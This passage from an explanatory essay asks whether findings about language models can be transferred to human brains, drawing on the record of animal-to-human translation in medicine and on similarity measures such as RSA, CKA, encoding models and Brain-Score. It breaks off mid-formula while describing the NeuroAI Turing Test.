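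A measured similarity between a brain and a network could work as circumstantial evidence in the same way, but the strength of that evidence depends on why the similarity exists. Frogs and squid are alike partly because they are related. Brains and networks would need to be alike for some other reason that also applies to the feature a researcher wants to transfer.

### Convergence on a shared task

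Unrelated systems can become similar because they face the same problem. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins have argued that this is especially likely when the problem is hard, because the variety of solutions goes down as the difficulty goes up. They call this the *contravariance principle*. It implies that two systems that can do an easy task may have little in common.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the idea into theorems about two networks, A and B. Let $z^A(x)$ and $z^B(x)$ be the vectors in corresponding layers for an input $x$, before each unit applies its nonlinear function. The layers match linearly if

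$$z^B(x) = T z^A(x) + a$$

for every input in the task, where the matrix $T$ and the vector $a$ stay the same throughout and lose no information. Regressions like the one Goldstein's team fitted look for an approximate match of this kind between a network and a brain. A unit-by-unit match is much stricter, since each unit in A must then correspond to a single unit in B, apart from a change of scale.

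Yamins and Nayebi prove that on a hard enough task the looser match implies the stricter one. If two networks match linearly at two adjacent layers, then in the earlier layer

$$\text{share of A's units that have a match in B} \geq \frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of units in A's layer, and $m$ is the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity the task forces that layer to use. If a task required 600 units out of 1,000, at least 60% would have a match. The reason is easiest to see with a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes on positive ones unchanged. Its response has a kink at zero. A linear map can't remove a kink, so the two layers can only match before and after the nonlinearity if their kinks are in the same places.

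Another theorem explains why the layers would match. It applies to minimal networks, which have no redundant units. If two such networks match linearly at a late layer, they also match unit by unit at every earlier layer, except in very rare cases. Any early disagreement would grow at each nonlinear step and show up at the end.

Experiments on networks give the idea some support. Yamins and Nayebi describe image classifiers that started from different random parameters and ended up with closely matching layers. Classifiers also develop units that respond to edges at particular angles, much like cells in the primary visual cortex, without being designed to. In another study, recurrent networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics across training runs, even though their parameters were less similar.

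These results are hard to apply to a brain and a language model. The theorems assume minimality, and Yamins and Nayebi only speculate that evolution made brains minimal to save energy. The theorems also assume that the two systems already match at some late layer. A language model's last step is to give a probability to every token. A listener picks out words from a stream of sound, understands what the speaker wants and perhaps answers, and it isn't clear which of these stages would correspond to the model's last layer. Brains also have limits that networks lack, such as slow cells and the need to grow from an embryo, and evolution may have arrived by accident at one of several workable solutions.

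In a transformer, the type of network most language models use, the unit-by-unit result holds inside the attention and feed-forward parts but not for the vector $h_\ell$ that passes from layer to layer. That vector can match linearly at best, so the theory gives no reason to expect any single number in it to correspond to a neuron.

A more general problem is how to tell which tasks are hard. Pigs, rats and people all dispose of phenol, but by different routes. Defenders of the principle can say that this is an easy task with many solutions, but unless they can measure difficulty independently, they could explain any similarity by calling the task hard and any difference by calling it easy. Yamins and Nayebi offer $m$ as a possible measure but have not estimated it for a real task.

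The *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that systems can develop similar representations without sharing a task. As Yamins and Nayebi describe it, networks trained on images and networks trained on text develop partly similar representations because pictures and sentences reflect the same world. If so, a brain and a language model should to some extent represent the same things as alike, for instance a dog as more like a wolf than like a chair. Yamins and Nayebi expect this similarity to be much weaker than the similarity between two solutions to one task. The hypothesis could support transferring a finding about what a system represents, but it offers little reason to think that two systems use the same operations, and even less to think that they share features that don't come from the outside world, such as how quickly a listener forgets.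 Both this hypothesis and the contravariance principle would gain support if more capable networks turned out to resemble brains more closely.

### Human text and deliberate design

Convergence is harder to establish for language models than for image classifiers. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they did not develop independently of human brains. This dependence suggests another substitute for shared ancestry, since whatever in the brain shapes what people write might also shape a model that learns to predict their writing.

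On this account, models should pick up the human regularities that leave traces in text, such as which words go together, which beliefs are common and which mistakes people often make. That is a good reason to expect similar behaviour and some reason to expect similar information, but a poor reason to expect a similar mechanism. Inheritance passes on the genes that build the mechanism, whereas text passes on only what the mechanism produced.

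In *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, Trott concludes only that if a model trained only on text behaves like people on some task, exposure to language is enough to produce that behaviour. People may still produce it in another way. Trott also lists differences in what models and people learn from. Models see far more words than any child hears, most of them written and in English. They receive these words already separated, whereas a child has to find them in the sounds. Post-training then adds feedback that is not part of ordinary text.

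Deliberate design might be a more promising justification, because the inventors of neural networks took the idea from the brain. If a designer copies a feature, researchers have reason to expect the copy to have that feature, and perhaps its direct consequences. Russo describes a case from markets where this worked well. Before the United States auctioned broadcasting licences in 1994, economists tested several sets of auction rules in the laboratory. The government adopted one of them, and the results were as expected. The real auction resembled the experiment in the relevant way because officials had built it to the same rules.

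Language models copy very little of the brain by comparison. Levy and Currie mention an insect-sized flapping robot that its engineers modelled "loosely" on flies. Such engineers want a machine that flies, so they can drop any feature of the insect that doesn't help. The developers of language models have had the same freedom. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, points out that they designed these systems as engineering tools, which reflect neither the brain's anatomy nor its biological constraints. Design therefore supports a transfer only for features that someone copied, and then only if the rest of the system doesn't change what those features do.

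### Language models as model organisms

A *model organism* is a species, such as the fruit fly, that biologists study intensively in order to learn about others. Neuroscientists who study vision can use rats, which have a visual system of their own. As Trott notes, those who study language have no such animal. Language models could fill the gap, since researchers can record from every unit and disable any of them. (AI safety researchers also speak of "model organisms", but they mean networks that they have deliberately trained to misbehave.)

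Toneva supports the idea because researchers have to discover the mechanisms inside a language model, much as they would in a mouse. Those mechanisms emerged in training without anyone choosing them. The builders of a traditional computational model, by contrast, choose a mechanism as a hypothesis and then test whether it explains the data.

Toneva's own research shows why a good match with brain recordings is not enough to justify a transfer. Language models that had received only text could predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. Written words with more letters usually have more speech sounds, so the models could succeed by tracking word length. When Toneva's team removed the information about word length from a model, it could no longer predict this activity. Toneva says the team noticed the problem only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex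 fairly well. This is another case of the extrapolator's circle, which will be harder to escape in brain areas that nobody understands.

Researchers who follow the proposal therefore have to find out what the network represents and computes, change it, and see which changes affect its match with the brain. If the match is poor, Toneva suggests improving it by training the network further on brain recordings, which she calls brain-tuning. Trott thinks language models could help with two kinds of question. One is how far exposure to language could explain human linguistic behaviour. The other is what a system represents on the way from input to output, and in what order. For example, a researcher might ask whether a network distinguishes the two meanings of "bank" before or after it distinguishes nouns from verbs. The answer would be a hypothesis about people that would still need testing in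 them.

Trott defends using imperfect models on the grounds that psychologists already rely heavily on university students, who are not typical of humanity. But students have human brains, and ancestry supports at least some generalisations from them to other people. In Levy and Currie's terms, a student or a fruit fly is a specimen of a wider group. They contrast specimens with theoretical models, such as the equations Vito Volterra wrote to explain the numbers of predators and prey in the Adriatic. The equations shared no ancestry with the fish, but Volterra had chosen every term and could compare each one with the fishery. A language model shares no ancestry with the brain either, and nobody knows its workings well enough to compare them with the brain's part by part.

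Researchers would have to make up for the lack of shared ancestry with experiments, and comparative process tracing suggests what these might look like for next-word prediction. They would first trace how GPT-2 turns the preceding words into a probability, disabling parts of it to confirm that they matter. Then they would look for stages where a listener is likely to differ. An obvious candidate is attention, which gives the model direct access to its activations for earlier words, while a listener has to rely on memory. To test this, they could change a word several sentences back and see whether the early brain signal changes when GPT-2's prediction does. If it doesn't, findings that depend on such distant words should not transfer. If it does, the case for transfer is stronger, but other differences could still matter. Researchers know that everything affecting GPT-2's prediction passes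 through a bottleneck, the vector after the last layer. They don't know whether the brain has a bottleneck for prediction, and they can't look for one in related species because none of them has language.

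## How often do findings in animals hold in people?

Laboratory animals share ancestry with people, and researchers can often test in people what they found in animals. Medicine therefore has a long record of how transfers between related species turn out. That record is difficult to reduce to a single success rate, because the rate depends on which findings one counts and what one accepts as success.

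### From animal studies to approved treatments

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) used 122 systematic reviews to track 367 therapies for 54 diseases. It checked whether each therapy had reached each of three stages: any human study, a randomised controlled trial (in which chance decides who gets the treatment), and regulatory approval. New therapies need time to reach these stages, so the main figures cover only the 281 whose first animal study was at least ten years old.

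| Field | Therapies | Any human study | Randomised trial | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Circulatory diseases, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Musculoskeletal diseases | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |

For all 367 therapies, the figures are 45%, 36% and 4%. The fields differ widely, but most of the groups are small, and the 20% for cancer represents three therapies. More than half of the 281 therapies were for circulatory diseases, and leaving those out would roughly double the overall approval rate.

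The sample may also overstate how often animal findings hold in people. Ineichen and colleagues found the therapies through reviews about translation from animals to people, and they suspect that researchers write more of these reviews in fields that have had some success. For 49 therapies, the first human study came before the first animal study, so animal results can't have been the reason for trying them in people.

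### How 86% and 5% can both be right

Ineichen and colleagues also report 86% concordance between positive results in animals and in people. This does not mean that 86% of the therapies that worked in animals went on to work in people. The figure comes from 62 therapies with at least five published animal studies each, and it is a ratio:

$$\text{concordance} = \frac{\text{share of human studies with a positive result}}{\text{share of animal studies with a positive result}}$$

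Of 1,496 animal studies, 79% were positive, compared with 62% of 515 human studies. Dividing the human percentage by the animal percentage gives 0.78. The published figure of 0.86 comes from a meta-analysis that calculates the ratio for each therapy and then combines the ratios. The paper describes the ratio as animal divided by human, but that would give a figure above 1 because animal studies were positive more often.

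A therapy can score well on this measure even if it doesn't work. If half of its animal studies and half of its human studies are positive, the ratio is a perfect 1, although such mixed results are weak evidence that it works in animals or people. Therapies that never reached people have no ratio. The human studies include small pilot studies and case series, and a positive result counted even if it wasn't on the study's main outcome. Ineichen and colleagues also relied on investigators' descriptions of their own results. In randomised trials alone, the share of positive results was 50%, which would reduce the simple ratio of totals to 0.64.

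So the 86% is how often studies of a selected group of therapies reported favourable results, while the 5% is the share of therapies that were approved. The gap was especially wide for circulatory diseases, where concordance was 88%, based on 12 therapies, but only 1% of 166 therapies gained approval.

Ineichen and colleagues think it more likely that both the animal studies and the early human studies were weak than that regulators are rejecting treatments that work. Melatonin and stem cells, for example, looked promising for stroke in both kinds of study, but neither has become standard treatment. If they are right, some of the 86% agreement is between two sets of unreliable studies.

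### Other ways of counting

In *Animal to human translation*, Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues (2019) collected 121 publications that compared results in animals and people, and found success rates from 0% to 100%. Five treatments for pancreatitis had positive results in 81% of animal studies but only 7.7% of human ones. Results agreed more closely for eight drugs for alcohol abuse, which had positive results in 45 of 49 animal studies (92%) and 56 of 76 human ones (74%).

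Some of this range comes from the choice of measure. One of the 121 publications, by Alden and colleagues, covers 287 drugs that researchers had tested in rodents to see whether they cause cancer, and the same data give four quite different answers depending on the measure.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Of the drugs that cause cancer in people, how many did so in rodents? (sensitivity) | 73% |
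| Of the drugs that caused cancer in rodents, how many do so in people? (positive predictive value) | 20% |
| Of the drugs that did not cause cancer in rodents, how many do not in people? (negative predictive value) | 90% |
| For how many drugs did rodents and people agree? (accuracy) | 51% |

Someone could cite the 73% to defend rodent tests or the 20% to criticize them. Even the 90% is less impressive than it looks, because about 85% of the drugs did not cause cancer in people, so calling every drug safe without testing any would have been right about 85% of the time. Leenaars and colleagues regard the evidence as a whole as inconclusive, because most of the publications did not explain how the drugs or studies were chosen.

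Approval rates also depend on what one counts. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small animals, mostly rats and mice. It found evidence of progress to human trials for 20% of the studies. Among the 83 drugs with enough clinical data to classify, regulators had approved three (3.6%) as new drugs for the use tested in animals.

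Entwistle and colleagues call 3.6% the true success rate and probably an upper bound. It is too high as a share of all drugs tried in animals, since all 83 drugs had already reached human trials. But it may be too low as a measure of how often findings in animals hold in people, because only 15 of the drugs had definitely failed in trials. Another 29 were approved for some other condition, and 27 were still experimental or were supplements such as curcumin that have no route to approval. Four more were approved for the tested use but did not count as new successes, in some cases because a similar drug had come first. Counting those four as successes and including only drugs with clear results gives 7 out of 22, or 32%. That is probably too high, because it excludes drugs whose trials were inconclusive.

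Enthusiasm among animal researchers poorly predicted whether a treatment would work in people. Studies of progesterone, erythropoietin, minocycline and cooling the body were the most likely to lead to human trials, but all four treatments failed or had inconclusive results in people.

### The stroke drug NXY-059

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain and the cells beyond it begin to die. The drug NXY-059 traps free radicals, reactive molecules that add to the damage, and its record in animals looked unusually complete. In 1999 a group of academics and companies listed criteria that a stroke drug should meet before human trials, such as working in more than one laboratory, in both sexes and in primates, and restoring abilities as well as saving tissue. *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia* (Macleod and colleagues, 2008) reports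 that 11 publications on mice, rats, rabbits and marmosets together met every criterion. Nine of them measured the volume of dead tissue, in a total of 408 animals, and the drug reduced it by 43% on average.

The first large human trial of NXY-059, with 1,722 patients, found a small reduction in disability. Shuaib, Lees and colleagues (2007), in *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke*, tried to confirm the benefit in 3,306 patients and found none. Diener, Lees and colleagues (2008), in *NXY-059 for the Treatment of Acute Stroke*, pooled the two trials. The odds ratio for a better outcome was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.13), where 1 means no effect. In the pooled data, 16.7% of patients given the drug died, compared with 16.5% of those given a placebo.

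The animal experiments had serious flaws. Only three of the nine publications reported assigning animals to treatment at random. In those three the drug reduced the damage by 20%, compared with 53% in the others. Similarly, the reduction was 25% in studies that concealed which animals would get the drug and 54% in studies that did not. Some researchers may not have known what random assignment was. In an earlier survey, some people who did animal stroke studies described random assignment as animals "being chosen at random from the cage", which could easily put the slowest animals in one group.

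The randomised studies still found some benefit, so poor methods may not be the whole explanation. In *Effects of NXY-059 in experimental stroke*, Bath, Gray and colleagues obtained data on individual animals, including some from four unpublished studies. They too found that the drug protected the brain, but they saw signs of publication bias and thought the true effect might be smaller.

The animals also differed from the patients. Of the patients in the second trial, 77% had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 7% of the animals, and the drug was much less effective in animals that had it. Half of the animals received the drug within 145 minutes, whereas patients in the second trial waited 228 minutes on average. Across both trials, only about 2% of patients were treated within two hours, so the trials provided little evidence about very early treatment. Too low a dose is a less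 likely explanation. Diener and colleagues report that 96% of the treated patients whose blood they measured had drug levels well above those that protected animals. But a drug in the blood may not reach tissue with a blocked blood supply, as Gao, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era*.

Nobody has established which of these differences mattered. According to *How to Pick a Neuroprotective Drug in Stroke Without Losing Your Mind?*, companies abandoned most failed stroke drugs instead of going back to animals to find out why they failed.

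A plausible explanation for a failure needs its own test. Gao and colleagues describe a trial in which another stroke drug, nerinetide, showed no overall benefit but seemed to help patients who had not received the clot-dissolving drug alteplase. Data from rats, monkeys and people suggested that alteplase caused the body to break nerinetide down. Researchers then tested nerinetide in 850 patients who had not received clot-dissolving drugs beforehand. About 45% of those on nerinetide regained their independence, compared with 46% on a placebo. Not every stroke trial has failed, though. In a Chinese trial with 1,216 patients, 57% of those on butylphthalide had a good outcome, compared with 44% on a placebo.

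### A harm that animals could not reveal

The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab worked in both animals and people, so it would count as a success by most measures of translation. It keeps immune cells out of the brain, where they would otherwise attack the insulation around nerve fibres. But this also weakens the brain's defences, and some patients developed a severe infection from a virus that many people carry harmlessly. Rodents don't have the virus, as Ineichen and colleagues note, so the animal studies could not have detected the danger.

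Larger groups and careful blinding would not have helped. A closer comparison of multiple sclerosis in the two species would not have helped either, because the harm came from something outside the disease. Comparative process tracing has the same weakness, since it can miss a difference that matters only for an outcome nobody has considered.

### The same data with opposite verdicts

Researchers can disagree about whether a model resembles its target even when they have the same data. Seok and colleagues measured which genes became more or less active in the blood of people with burns or injuries, and of volunteers given a bacterial toxin (*Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, 2013). They compared these changes with those in the corresponding genes of mice with similar conditions. For the genes that changed significantly in people, the changes in mice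 explained at most about 10% of the variation in the human changes.

Takao and Miyakawa (2015) reanalysed the data and reached the opposite conclusion, replacing "poorly" in the original paper's title with "greatly" in their own. They looked only at genes that had changed significantly in both species. Of these, 77% to 93% had changed in the same direction, and the rank correlations were between 0.43 and 0.68.

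Both results can be correct. Suppose that 100 genes respond in patients and only 20 of them also respond in mice, 17 in the same direction. Mice look like a poor guide if we count all 100 genes, because 80 of them barely respond in mice, but counting only the other 20 gives 85% agreement. That agreement is real, because unrelated responses would match in direction only about half the time, but it leaves out the genes on which the species differ most.

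Takao and Miyakawa's result shows that mice and people share part of their response to inflammation. It is less useful for deciding whether to trust a new result in mice, because selecting genes that respond in both species requires the human data, which is the extrapolator's circle again. A researcher who has only mice needs to know how many of the genes that respond in mice also respond in people, and neither headline figure gives that number. Researchers who compare networks with brains must similarly choose which parts of the brain to include.

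### Why transfers fail

The causes of failure fall into four groups, and all of them have counterparts in comparisons between brains and networks.

| Cause | Example from animals | Counterpart for brains and networks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak experiments | NXY-059 studies without random assignment | a network predicts brain activity only because it tracks word length |
| Publication bias | unpublished studies of NXY-059 | a team tries many networks or layers and reports only the best match |
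| Mismatched conditions | early treatment of healthy animals | people listen to a story while the network reads a transcript |
| Differences in mechanism | pigs and people dispose of phenol by different routes | a network has direct access to earlier words, while a listener relies on memory |

Weak experiments and publication bias can produce findings that are wrong even about the animals, so they are not really failures of transfer. Researchers can discover such errors by repeating the experiment properly in animals. Entwistle and colleagues count publication bias as part of the failure of animal models. That makes sense for someone deciding how far to trust the published literature, but it may make animals look less like people than they are.

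Mismatched conditions can keep findings from transferring, but researchers can often correct the mismatch without changing the source system. In studies of cardiac arrest, for instance, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and patients after about 19.4, so experimenters could have waited longer before treating the animals. Experiments can also be too uniform. Green notes in *Animal Models of Human Disease* that standard animals and procedures make results easier to reproduce but may represent the variety of real patients badly. Similarly, results from testing one network on one story may not hold for other networks or stories.

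Differences in mechanism remain even after researchers have corrected everything else. For brains and language models, these differences should be researchers' main concern, because there is no shared ancestry to make them less likely. The natalizumab case is also a reason to look beyond the mechanism in question. A model that predicts the next word as people do may still lack something that changes how people respond in a conversation, such as tiredness or a wish to please the speaker.

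### Why approval rates are not a base rate for brains and networks

The 5% is a poor starting estimate of how often findings about networks hold in brains, because the two kinds of transfer are too different. To gain approval, a drug has to help patients enough to justify its risks, and a company has to pay for the trials. Some drugs fail because they are toxic or because their sponsor runs out of money. A claim that certain sentences excite the brain's language areas faces neither obstacle, and it can be correct even if the effect is small and has no practical use.

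For that reason one might expect findings about networks to hold more often than 5% of the time. But brains and networks have no common ancestry, which is a reason to expect them to hold less often. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so the approval rate can't be used as an upper or lower limit. The rate also varies within medicine, from 0% to 20% across the fields that Ineichen and colleagues studied.

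A usable base rate would have to come from brains and networks themselves. Researchers would need to list predictions made from one system before anyone tested them in the other, including those that failed, and count predictions about responses separately from claims about mechanism.

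## How is similarity between a network and a brain measured?

Researchers can't compare a network's activations with a brain recording number by number, because they don't know which numbers correspond. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, used fMRI recordings with about 200,000 voxels per person. A layer in the tested language models has at most a few thousand units, and no unit corresponds to a particular voxel. Researchers can instead compare how each system relates the stimuli to one another, or use regression to construct a correspondence. Both approaches ignore some differences between the systems, which limits what a high score can show.

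### Representational similarity analysis

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, introduced a method that compares relations among stimuli. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether two systems treat the same pairs of stimuli as alike. Suppose a network with two units and a person with three recorded voxels both receive four words, with these invented activations:

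| Word | Network (units 1, 2) | Brain (voxels 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| mouse | 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| horse | 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |
| cup | 3, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| table | 3, 2 | 0, 2, 2 |

Unit 1 separates animals from objects, and unit 2 separates small things from large ones. The next step is to calculate how differently each system responds to each pair of words. A simple measure is the squared distance

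$$d_{ij} = \sum_k (a_{ik} - a_{jk})^2$$

where $a_{ik}$ is the activation of unit or voxel $k$ for word $i$. For "mouse" and "table", the network's value is $(1-3)^2 + (1-2)^2 = 5$, and the brain's is $(2-0)^2 + (1-2)^2 + (0-2)^2 = 9$.

| Pair | Network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| mouse, horse | 1 | 2 |
| mouse, cup | 4 | 5 |
| mouse, table | 5 | 9 |
| horse, cup | 5 | 5 |
| horse, table | 4 | 5 |
| cup, table | 1 | 2 |

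Researchers usually arrange these values in a grid called a representational dissimilarity matrix, with one row and one column per stimulus. The RSA score is the correlation between the two systems' lists of values, here 0.86. The lists can be compared even though one system has two channels and the other has three, because each list has one value per pair of words.

Real studies use many more stimuli. The 243 sentences in Parra's data form 29,403 pairs. Each sentence appears in 242 of these pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and a test that treats them as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is. Researchers also have to choose how to measure distance and how to compare the lists, and both choices can change the score.

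### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative of RSA that uses similarities instead of distances. First, researchers subtract each unit's average activation, which is the "centring". Then they multiply the activations for two stimuli unit by unit and add up the products. Doing this for every pair of stimuli, including each stimulus with itself, gives a matrix $K$ for the network and a matrix $L$ for the brain. The score is

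$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K, K)\;\text{HSIC}(L, L)}}$$

In the simplest version of CKA, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) amounts to multiplying the matching entries of the two matrices and adding up the results. For the four words above, CKA is $22 / \sqrt{17 \times 31}$, or 0.96, while the RSA score for the same numbers was 0.86, so scores on the two measures can't be compared directly. The simple version can give unrelated systems a high score when there are many units and few stimuli, and Parra used a corrected version.

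### Encoding models and the noise ceiling

An encoding model predicts brain recordings from a network's activations, as Goldstein's team did for the podcast. Researchers give the network and the person the same stimuli, choose a layer, and fit a separate regression for each voxel or electrode. Many use ridge regression, which finds the weights

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{i} (y_i - x_i \cdot w)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

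where $x_i$ is the layer's vector for stimulus $i$, $y_i$ is the voxel's response, and $w$ has one weight for each unit. The last term penalises large weights. A layer often has more units than the experiment has sentences, so without the penalty the regression could fit the data perfectly, noise included, and then predict new sentences badly.

The researchers then use $\hat{w}$ to predict responses to stimuli left out of the fitting, and correlate the predictions with the recordings. Parra divided the 243 sentences into five parts and tested the regression on each part after fitting it on the other four. Parra then averaged the correlations across voxels. Researchers usually repeat the procedure for every layer. Reporting only the best layer inflates the score somewhat, unless they choose that layer using separate data.

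Even a perfect model could not predict the noise in a recording. To estimate the noise ceiling, which is the best score possible given that noise, researchers can present each stimulus several times and split the repetitions into two halves. Suppose a voxel's responses in the two halves correlate at $r_{12} = 0.5$. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of all the repetitions together:

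$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2 r_{12}}{1 + r_{12}} = 0.67 \qquad \text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}} = 0.82$$

The square root is there because reliability compares two noisy recordings, whereas a perfect prediction would have no noise of its own. The brain score is then

$$\text{brain score} = \frac{\text{correlation between prediction and recording}}{\text{noise ceiling}}$$

so a correlation of 0.41 would become a brain score of 0.5. Feather and colleagues also correct for noise in the regression itself, since researchers fit it to noisy recordings. They apply a similar correction to RSA.

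Dividing by the ceiling raises a score substantially when the recordings are poor. Parra's ceiling was 0.32, and the best language model scored 0.65. Its average correlation before the division was only about 0.21, so its predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation in a typical voxel. The division avoids penalizing the model for scanner noise, but it also makes the score depend on how well researchers have estimated the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.40, the same predictions would have scored 0.52.

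Brain scores also depend on how much data is used to fit the regression. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, found that scores rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recordings. A network can therefore score higher in one study than in another without being any more like a brain.

### Brain-Score

In 2018 Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues turned these methods into a public benchmark called *Brain-Score*, for networks that recognise objects in images. They used recordings from 88 neurons in V4, an intermediate stage of the visual system, and 168 in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later stage. The recordings came from two macaque monkeys that had viewed 2,560 images, each about 50 times. The team predicted each neuron's response from a network's activations, using a regression that first reduces the activations to a few components. The score for each area was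 the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses across its neurons.

The benchmark also compared behaviour. In an online experiment, 1,472 people saw images for a tenth of a second each and chose which of two objects each image had contained. A network scored well if the images that were difficult for people were also difficult for the network, so a network that made no errors could not get a perfect score. The overall Brain-Score was the average of the V4, IT and behaviour scores.

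According to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score*, the project has since grown to cover both vision and language, and compares networks with brain activity and behaviour in dozens of datasets. The vision benchmarks cover several brain regions, species and recording methods. BERG's *brainscore vision*, a tool for generating predicted brain responses, supports hundreds of the models that researchers have submitted.

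A shared benchmark makes it harder for researchers to choose a dataset that favours their own network. But Schrimpf and colleagues assumed that the networks most similar to the brain in function would also have the most similar mechanisms. The scores can't test this assumption because they measure only functional similarity. To say more about mechanism, researchers need to know which differences the scores leave out.

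Small differences in rank may not mean much either. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals for the 30 highest-scoring models on one of Brain-Score's behavioural measures, which records whether networks and people make errors on the same images. Below the leader, the intervals were so wide that any of the other models in the top ten could have been second best.

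### What each measure ignores

Rotating a network's activations doesn't change an RSA score based on squared distances, because the distances between words stay the same. But in a rotated version of the two-unit network, each unit might respond to a mixture of size and being alive. A high RSA score therefore can't show that individual units respond to the same things as individual neurons or voxels.

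Encoding models ignore more, because a regression can undo any linear change to the activations that loses no information. If unit 2 in the example became four times as active for every word, the regression would give it a quarter of the weight. Ridge regression is a little less flexible, because it penalises large weights and so favours units with large activations. Parra removed that advantage by rescaling every unit to the same spread before fitting.

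| Measure | Changes to the network that leave the score the same | What a high score can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (with squared distances) and simple CKA | rotating all the activations, multiplying them all by one number, or adding a constant to a unit | individual units that respond to quite different things from neurons or voxels |
| Encoding model (without a penalty) | any reversible linear change, including stretching some units more than others | a feature that dominates the network's activity but is barely present in the brain's, or the reverse |

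Encoding models also test only one direction, predicting the brain from the network. If a network contains a thousand features and the brain uses ten of them, the regression can give the other 990 a weight of zero. The network could then get an excellent score even though most of what it represents has no counterpart in the recordings. Predicting the network from the brain would expose this, and some researchers now test both directions.

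These differences can change which network ranks as most similar to the brain. The table below compares the original two-unit network with two variants. In the stretched network, unit 2 is four times as active. The one-unit network lacks unit 2, so its activations don't distinguish a mouse from a horse.

| Network | RSA | CKA | Regression (average correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
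| Stretched | 0.11 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| One unit | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

The regression here has no penalty and, with only four words, no held-out data. RSA and CKA rank the one-unit network well above the stretched one, and regression reverses the order. Neither ranking is wrong. The stretched network has all the information in the brain's three voxels but gives size far too much weight, while the one-unit network gets the main distinction right but lacks information about size.

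Researchers disagree about how often this happens with real networks. Feather and colleagues argue that regression and RSA generally favour the same kinds of network and training, across several species and brain areas. Soni and colleagues compared the measures in 2024 and found that the choice of measure affects how networks rank and which layer best matches which brain area. Both could be right if the measures agree about large differences between networks but not about close competitors. A claim that one network is slightly more like the brain than another should therefore hold on several measures.

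### Matching through different features

The stimuli can also make two systems look alike when they respond to entirely different things. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, imagine one system that represents only how surfaces reflect light and another that represents only shape. Suppose the two systems respond as follows, with invented numbers:

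| Object | Gloss system | Roundness system |
|---|---|---|
| balloon | 9 | 9 |
| light bulb | 8 | 8 |
| brick | 2 | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 1 |
| fork | 8 | 2 |
| tennis ball | 2 | 8 |

The RSA score for the balloon, light bulb, brick and dog is a perfect 1 because the glossy objects also happen to be the round ones. CKA and regression would give perfect scores too. Replacing the light bulb and the brick with a fork and a tennis ball lowers the RSA score to −0.31, although neither system has changed.

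Dujmović and colleagues then produced the same effect with real recordings from the macaque experiment that Brain-Score had used. They added a small patch, which the monkeys had never seen, to each image. The patch's position indicated the object's category, and they placed the patches for two categories close together if the monkeys' IT cortex responded similarly to them. A network trained on these images learned to rely entirely on the patch and performed at about chance without it. Yet when the patches were present, its RSA score with the monkeys' recordings matched that of a network trained on ordinary images.

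The team used the monkeys' recordings to decide where the patches should go, and such a coincidence may be unlikely unless someone arranges it. In a further experiment, they used only the way the categories nest. They marked each image with a single pixel, placing the pixels for faces and bodies, for example, near each other and farther from those for inanimate objects. The resulting network matched recordings from human IT as well as an ordinary network did, and networks with randomly placed pixels did significantly worse. This kind of coincidence is more likely to occur in practice, because many features follow the same nesting. Dogs and cats, for example, resemble each other more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture.

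Dujmović and colleagues call this kind of mistaken inference "not just possible but also probable". Their experiments show that it is possible and make it plausible, but they concede that they can't tell whether such features explain the matches in published studies. To find out, researchers would need to identify the features and choose stimuli that separate them, as the fork and the tennis ball do. Studies of language have the same problem, because longer sentences tend to have more complex grammar and more content.

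Some philosophers hold that what a system represents consists only in how its internal states relate to one another. On that view, the gloss and roundness systems represent the first four objects in the same way. But this makes little difference to transfer, because using the gloss system to predict how the roundness system would respond to a fork would still give the wrong answer.

### Another brain as the standard

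A brain score of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing how high a good model should score. One standard is the noise ceiling, the score a model would get by perfectly predicting one person's repeatable responses. Even another person's brain would not reach it, because people differ. Feather and colleagues propose a different standard, the NeuroAI Turing Test. A network passes if it is as similar to a brain as one brain is to another and its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the people or animals it is compared with.

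To apply the test to brain activity, researchers choose a measure $M$ and calculate two sets of values, correcting both for noise:

$$\Delta_{\text{brains}} = \{M(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\} \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{M(X_m, X_i)\}$$

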